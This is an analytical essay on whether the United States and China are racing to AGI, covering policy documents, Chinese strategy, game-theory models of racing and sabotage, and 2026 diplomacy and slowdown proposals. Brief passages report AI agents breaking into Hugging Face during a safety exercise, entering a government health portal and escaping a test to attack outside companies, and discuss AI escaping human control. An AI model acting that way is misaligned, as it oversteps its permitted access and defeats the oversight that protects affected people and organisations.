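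A country can also race against a rival that has dropped out. American and British scientists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had given up any serious attempt in 1942. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, from papers that an American intelligence team captured in Strasbourg, and they continued working on the bomb even then.

### How Washington came to see a race

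In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is more than the talent argument requires. The commission wanted the government to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts, and the Pentagon to give top priority to the supplies those companies needed. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report offered little evidence of a comparable effort in China.

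Two months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) made the same comparison in a memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. The memo called for several "moonshot" programmes at once, including one that would put a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge. SCSP thought the country could afford more than one because AGI depended less purely on hardware than the space race had.

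SCSP named two Chinese institutes that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), and noted that the United States had no named national AGI programme. Zhu Songchun, another of the few but influential returnees, left a professorship in Los Angeles in 2020 to found BIGAI. The memo comes closest to the talent argument in a footnote, where SCSP says that China might soon have more AI researchers and engineers than the United States.

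The White House described a different race in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, said that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and so gain wide economic and military benefits. The plan's three priorities were faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. A country could win such a race without building AGI, and the race would have no clear finishing point.

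In November 2025, Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, borrowing the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project to describe its urgency and ambition. But it is a quite different project, which aims to speed up science by applying AI to the national laboratories' data.

Trump's statements in 2026 are hard to interpret because he has renamed AI "superintelligence", a word that writers on AI normally use for machines far more capable than any person. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States was proud to lead the world in "superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This is good evidence that he wants to stay ahead in AI, but almost none that he has AGI in mind.

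Not everyone building the technology wants to rush towards it, either. In an essay on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. He called on AI researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

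### Who gains from talk of a race?

AI companies benefit most obviously from the idea of a race. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2023 that technology companies were using the supposed race with China to fend off regulation. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House fits that description. The company asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material, arguing that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American ones did not.

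Military suppliers may benefit too. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that proposed the Manhattan-style programme, told reporters that China was racing towards AGI. At the time he was advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American armed forces.

People also use the race to support opposite policies, so appealing to it does little to settle disputes between them. Amodei invokes competition with China to argue for strict controls on chip exports. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted to sell chips to China, arguing that this would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In November 2025, he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race.

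The framing could be true even though it is convenient, and its defenders have some good points. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That reason applies whether or not anybody builds AGI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough behind to believe that it can catch up, and the measured lags of four to seven months support his view.

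Defenders can also cite the German example. The Allies couldn't see that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe, so their fear was reasonable at the time. The comparison works less well for China, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and methods and the government publishes its plans, which gives outsiders much more evidence than the Allies had.

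### What the Chinese government wants from AI

Most of these plans are about using AI. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, said that the country should become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are more concrete. They call for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It isn't obvious how officials will measure penetration, but the targets are definite enough to give local governments and state companies something to work towards.

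The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in the same direction. Its target industries include "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world.

Chinese leaders have also mentioned AGI. In April 2023, the Politburo, which is near the top of the Communist Party, told officials to attach importance to developing it. But the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, which had been released a few months earlier, and that may be all the Politburo meant.

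| Document | Date | Who issued it | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan | 2017 | Chinese government | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 |
| Commission's recommendation | November 2024 | Advisers to Congress | Reach AGI first |
| SCSP memo | January 2025 | Private policy group | Dominate in AGI |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | White House | Have the largest AI ecosystem |
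| AI Plus guidelines | August 2025 | Chinese government | Spread AI through the economy and public services |

Only the two American documents that aren't government policy make AGI the main aim. The official plans of both countries describe a broader and vaguer competition.

### Chinese scholars who would rather apply AI

Some Chinese scholars think their country should leave the pursuit of AGI to the Americans. In *China's AI Strategy*, published in September 2025, Di Dongsheng compares the American approach to a Daoist seeking immortality. He says Americans hope that a general model will one day have a sudden enlightenment and become godlike, and fear that China will get there first. He compares China to a skilled craftsman, improving AI for one mine, port or hospital at a time. Di teaches international relations at Renmin University in Beijing and often talks to officials at the planning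 agency and the foreign ministry, so his views may have some influence.

Di doubts that AI will ever reach the point the Americans hope for, and he expects their investment bubble to burst before 2030. He could still be right about the bubble, but his picture of what AI can do has dated quickly. He thought some firms were finding that AI wrote code more slowly than their own programmers, and within a year AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

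Huang Ping, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, makes an argument that depends less on AGI being out of reach. In *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Sinification's translation of his essay, he argues that China is relatively weak at making original breakthroughs (going "from 0 to 1") and strong at scaling up and selling what already exists (going "from 1 to 10"). He would therefore spend less on basic research than some want. Under his proposal, state-owned companies and government departments would create demand for AI by buying it, and local governments would support firms that improved it. He thinks China should aim to keep roughly level with the United States instead of trying to crush it.

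Huang draws partly on his team's two years of interviews with research institutes and companies in southern and eastern China, which rated the country's technology much lower than the public does. He also blames a cultural tradition of learning for practical use. That explanation is weaker, because China's traditions are much older than its recent successes in AI research, including residual networks. But if Huang is right about the pattern, whatever its cause, China's talent pool is weaker evidence that China will get to AGI first. Hundreds of thousands of very able engineers could make China excellent at going from 1 to 10 even if someone else makes the first breakthrough.

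### Several races, or several routes to AGI?

Brookings largely agrees with these scholars about what China is doing. It thinks Chinese companies are racing towards other goals, namely cheaper models, wider adoption and AI in physical products, and talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. They do this partly by choice and partly because they lack chips and money. Brookings also suggests that the United States may be pursuing the wrong goal.

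CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but denies that it has neglected AGI. CSET was responding to opinion pieces by Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, who criticised the United States for its narrow focus on AGI and praised China for applying AI. (Schmidt chairs SCSP, whose memo had asked for AGI moonshots.) According to CSET, the Chinese state backs several routes to AGI at the same time, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and embodied AI.

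The two accounts differ partly in how they classify the same work. Brookings counts robots and self-driving cars as evidence that China is pursuing something other than AGI. CSET quotes leading Chinese scientists who think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because a machine that acts in the world can keep learning from it. So a subsidy for humanoid robots could be industrial policy, AGI research or both, and the official who approves it doesn't have to decide which.

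CSET has probably shown that China wants AGI, but how much each side spends and what it gives up are better evidence of whether China is hurrying towards it. Brookings put the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced for 2026 at $650 billion, an average of about $160 billion each. In 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, which is roughly a ninth of that average per year. It has since talked of spending more.

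The chip shortage explains only some of that difference. Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 even when Washington allowed sales, and Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them. A government that believed the first country to build AGI would dominate the world should have bought every H200 it could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about making its own chips, even if that slowed its AI companies for a few years. It may also have feared that Washington would cut off supplies again, or that the chips weren't secure. The import limits still seem to me the best evidence that China isn't sprinting to AGI.

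China's AI companies don't all share the government's priorities. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who discuss AGI. Liang told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that AGI was DeepSeek's goal and might be two, five or ten years away. He said the problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also said the top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but that perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself. In September 2025, Wu called AGI a certainty and only a first step towards superintelligence.

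These exceptions matter because DeepSeek and Alibaba make some of China's best models. If the race is between companies, both are in it. But an American company's closest rival is usually another American company, which is a few weeks behind, while Chinese companies are several months behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have strong reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

CNAS offers the most balanced judgement. Its report uses four interpretations of developments in China to assess whether the country is pursuing AGI, and how hard. It concludes that no single interpretation is enough, and that China's approach is a messy, still-changing mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

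That judgement fits the rest of the evidence well. China's planners, city governments, state institutes and company founders want different things, so outsiders can support almost any single account by choosing whom to quote. But the judgement could quickly become outdated. If an American AGI seemed close, or AI began to give the United States clear military advantages, Beijing could make AGI its top priority within months.

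### Is there a finishing line?

A race needs a point at which one side has won. In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. But CNAS warns that these phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders can't observe it. People also define AGI so differently that each country could claim to have reached it first.

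Even if it were clear when a country had reached AGI, getting there a few months early would be worth little unless that country could make its lead last or use it decisively. CNAS takes that possibility seriously enough to recommend that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. It also wants the United States to be ready to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The second recommendation makes sense only if a country that comes second can still recover.

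The two countries are more clearly competing for users abroad. The White House wants other countries to build on American AI. Di wants China to win over developing countries with cheap, open models, using subsidies and diplomatic pressure, and selling at a loss if necessary. Price and openness matter a great deal in that contest, where Alibaba's Qwen is already doing well.

Di thinks supremacy in AI will ultimately depend on using the data of billions of people and on attracting and keeping talented workers. On this view, China could benefit greatly from its talent pool without trying to reach AGI first.

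### Talks between the two governments in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. China's commerce ministry says the two sides held a first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi visited Washington later that month, and the governments agreed on regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it "AI". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording,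 according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to use "AI".

An incident channel would be hard to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would likely prompt a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects warnings to be reserved for more serious incidents, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

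Recent events make the need fairly concrete. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for a deliberate American attack. A quick call from Washington could help if Washington knew what had happened and Beijing believed the explanation.

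Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, which affects Chinese companies that rent compute abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. At the meeting, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

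Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. This could be an important step beyond the narrower understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that people and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA did not find the new agreement in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

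On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel either. So by the end of November, six months of diplomacy had produced an agreement to keep talking, a promised channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons. This was modest, though Sam Bresnick of CSET had told VOA that simply starting a conversation about risks was the most realistic goal. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

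## What happens if both countries act on the argument?

Suppose Washington accepts the talent argument and hurries to build AGI before China's larger pool of talent takes effect. To Beijing, this looks like an attempt to cancel one of China's main advantages. China then has a reason to hurry too, even if it had planned to spend the decade putting AI into factories and hospitals. Washington can then cite China's effort as proof that it was right to hurry.

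Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state arms to make itself safer, a rival can't be sure the weapons are only for defence and so arms too, and both end up in more danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI could make the dilemma worse. Governments can't count a rival's AI the way they count its missiles, and tests of what AI can do are imprecise. The two countries may therefore disagree about which is ahead, and could even go to war with both expecting to win.

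A race could end in defeat or war, as earlier arms races could. Rendall and colleagues add that people could lose control of an AI far more capable than they are, a danger those earlier races didn't have. If that happened, both countries would lose. Hurrying makes loss of control more likely because testing and safeguards take time.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

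A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures hostility. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The other important number is µ, which sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 1, a team with no skill that takes no precautions ties with the most skilled team possible taking every precaution. A team gains less by skipping precautions when µ is larger.

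Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε × *s* × *e* ÷ µ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

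*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

The table shows the chance of disaster from this formula and from the corresponding ones for teams that know more, with µ at 1.

| Teams | Hostility *e* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

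More teams and more hostility both raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. The smaller its lead, the more risk it has to take to keep the second team from overtaking it.

Ignorance was a reasonable assumption in 2013, when nobody knew which kind of research would lead to powerful AI. The last column is now closer to reality, because companies release their models and outsiders can measure how far each one trails the leader. A lead of a few months may therefore leave little room for caution.

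Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce the risk. That seems to favour a single American AGI project like the one the US-China commission proposed, since it would replace several competing companies. But a national project could make the rivalry with China more hostile. If five teams with hostility of 0.5 became two with hostility of 1, the risk in the last column would stay at 67%.

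Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real AI projects, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Some safety work makes AI more reliable and so easier to sell, and competition could encourage that kind of work.

### A game between two countries

A smaller game, with invented numbers, shows why beliefs about the rival matter. Each country develops AGI either carefully or hurriedly. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster that ruins both countries, and the chance that it does is 5% if it was developed carefully and 30% if it was developed hurriedly. A hurried country always beats a careful one, and two countries that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning. For each country, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 and a rival's safe win is worth *v*, which is the same as 1 − *e* in the earlier model.

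A country can then expect:

- 0.95 × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2 if both are careful
- 0.70 × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2 if both hurry
- 0.70 if it hurries and its rival is careful
- 0.70 × *v* if it is careful and its rival hurries

| Value of a rival's win | Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 0 | Careful | 0.475 | 0 |
| *v* = 0 | Hurried | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| *v* = 0.8 | Careful | 0.855 | 0.56 |
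| *v* = 0.8 | Hurried | 0.70 | 0.63 |

If *v* is 0, each country does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and get 0.35 each, although both would have got 0.475 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *v* is 0.8, each country does best to do what its rival does, whether that is hurrying or being careful. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because both countries would prefer that both be careful, and each will be careful if it believes the other will be.

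The switch comes at a *v* of about 0.47, where 0.95 × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2 equals 0.70. Just above that point, a country does better by being careful only if it is almost certain that its rival will be careful too. The chance of that must be at least 93% at a *v* of 0.5, 70% at 0.6 and 31% at 0.8.

The switch also depends on the risk of hurrying. It would come at 0.79 if that risk were 15% instead of 30%, and at 0.05 if it were 50%. So two people with the same opinion of China can disagree about racing because they disagree about how dangerous hurried AI is.

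The talent argument lowers *v*. Anyone who believes that a lead in AGI would last, and that talent decides national competition, must expect a rival's victory to be very damaging. Both countries can end up hurrying even if only one believes this. If *v* is 0 for the United States and 0.8 for China, the United States hurries whatever China does, and China's best reply is to hurry too. The United States then gets 0.35 and China gets 0.63, instead of the 0.475 and 0.855 they would have had if neither had hurried.

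### Could talk of a race start one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to AGI while China puts long-term development first. He has called the story of a race to decisive advantage a dangerous fiction, partly because it could be self-fulfilling. The game shows how that could happen. If Chinese leaders hear that the United States intends to dominate them, their *v* falls, and if they see it hurrying, they should hurry whatever their *v* is.

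Some American statements give them good reason to worry. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites Amodei's hope that democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who took this literally would put *v* close to zero.

An article on Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, objects that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. If so, the country that comes second loses less than talk of a race implies, and *v* is higher.

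The evidence that China isn't sprinting to AGI supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. But changing how American officials talk would solve only part of the problem, because Chinese leaders can also see what American companies are building, and those companies would still be racing one another. If talk of a race did lead China to start a crash programme, calling the race a fiction would no longer help, because the United States would have a real rival to deal with, whoever was to blame.

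### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is extremely dangerous under the same assumptions used to justify it. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

War is the most immediate danger. If a country expects a rival's superintelligence project to leave it defenceless, it has a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. The United States could avoid provoking such an attack only if China didn't understand superintelligence, didn't know about the project or expected to win the race. If China didn't understand superintelligence, the United States would have nobody to race, and such a large project would be very hard to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be too close for either side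 to spend time on safety.

Good security wouldn't solve this problem. It would keep Chinese spies from stealing the American research and erasing the lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

The same assumptions also make losing control more likely and more harmful. An AI able to defeat any army could also overpower the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very fast to become that powerful before rivals caught up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if people could control the AI, the few who did would be far more powerful than everyone else in their country. They might be able to stage a coup and destroy the American democracy that the race was meant to protect.

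Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, while the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because they assume mutual restraint is much better than the other outcomes. In the game above, the required chance can be as high as 93%.

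They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks its superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as an escape. So it goes ahead, despite the danger to humanity. Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement could lower the 20%. Much of their case therefore depends on whether such an agreement would work.

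The trap undermines the talent argument less than it does plans for military domination. If AGI did the work of researchers for years and gradually made the United States richer, China would have little reason to risk a war. But the talent argument is urgent only if the American lead would last, and the more durable and decisive that lead looks, the more reason China has to prevent it.

### Sabotage and first strikes

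Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. States can already damage one another's AI projects, for example with cyberattacks, so a government that expects sabotage may decide not to start a project its rivals would find threatening. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents this as a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not as a call for attacks.

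Deterrence of this kind can work in the game above. Suppose *v* is 0, and a careful country can sabotage a hurried one with probability *q*, after which the careful country wins the race. Hurrying against a careful rival is then worth 0.70 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the 0.475 from being careful if *q* is above about 32%. Sabotage that worked one time in three could therefore make caution the better choice even between bitter enemies, provided that it didn't start a war.

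Sabotage would be much harder to time than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked, but a country sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act before the AI is finished, so it has to judge how close the project is. Acting too late would achieve nothing, and a country that acts too early may attack an ordinary commercial data centre.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing data centres would be more reliable, but the researchers find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it.

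That reluctance might not last if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of most advanced chips, more likely to turn into a war. And by speeding up military AI development, it could leave leaders less time to think in any crisis.

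Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with others. This is weak evidence, since players risk nothing by attacking, but it suggests that sabotage is a fairly obvious option for anyone who expects to lose.

### What if only one side holds back?

The most common reply to these critics is that American restraint would give the lead to an authoritarian state. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

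In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he considers the grave danger of a Chinese lead to be "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give China military domination. These questions matter because the reply depends on *v* being low.

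It also depends on what a disaster would involve. In the game, being careful becomes the best response to a careful rival once a disaster is worse than the rival's win by nine tenths of the difference between winning and losing. Human extinction could easily be worse than a rival's win by nine times that difference, which would put *v* at 0.9. So someone who believes that hurrying carries a 30% risk of extinction should prefer mutual restraint, even if they think a Chinese victory would be dreadful. If the disaster would be a bad but recoverable accident, the same person might be right to race.

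Roussel and colleagues build a fuller model in which a leader and a follower each decide whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. They find four possible outcomes, depending mainly on the size of the gap and the cost of disaster:

- Both pause, because each fears disaster so much that it would pause even if the other raced.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a disaster. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
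- Each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
- The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Opponents of American restraint fear the last case. In the model, doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, though they think growing fear of disaster is creating more. Their paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

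Agreements are also hard to verify. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections have to prove that a country is complying without revealing its other military secrets. This is hardest when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, and when it is used throughout a country. AI meets both conditions, and Katzke and Futerman concede that a treaty covering AI in general would probably fail.

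They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone. Building it would require enormous data centres, which satellites could see, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could add further evidence. But the AI that the talent argument relies on is much closer to an ordinary product. A data centre used to provide coding help to businesses could also run a million artificial researchers, and a satellite photograph wouldn't show which it was doing. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, which companies and armies want to keep secret.

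### Slowing down without losing the lead

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included chief executives and chief scientists, and Willison later counted 1,324 names.

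The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever became necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments have to lay this groundwork in advance, or they will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods.

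The companies face the same problem with one another as the two countries do, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a prisoner's dilemma. The letter appeared soon after AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked outside companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

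In January, as Semafor reported, Amodei had wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he had decided that they were moving too fast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons, the loss-of-control incidents and AI's growing ability to build its successors. He proposes three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety promises.
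2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei doesn't want the slowdown to let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

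Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this combination some support, because a team that is further ahead can be more careful. But how careful it can be also depends on how hostile the second team is towards it, since a more hostile team will take bigger risks to overtake. Doubling the lead therefore doesn't let the leading team be more careful if it also doubles that hostility. Chip controls could have both effects, since they hold China back and convince its leaders that the United States wants to keep it down.

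Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. But China's best models are only about four to seven months behind, so the United States can't slow down for that long and stay ahead unless China slows down as well. That might happen partly without any intervention, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Otherwise, slowing China down would require either much tighter controls or its agreement.

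China has little reason to agree to a proposal meant to keep it in second place. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He now wants American law to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement and slow the most advanced AI more generally. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. If they prove trustworthy, their methods might eventually help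 with verification between countries, though neither Beijing nor Washington would readily let the other's inspectors into its AI companies.

Amodei also argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set this example, and is pushing others to race too. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent, but says a company has more influence when it leads.
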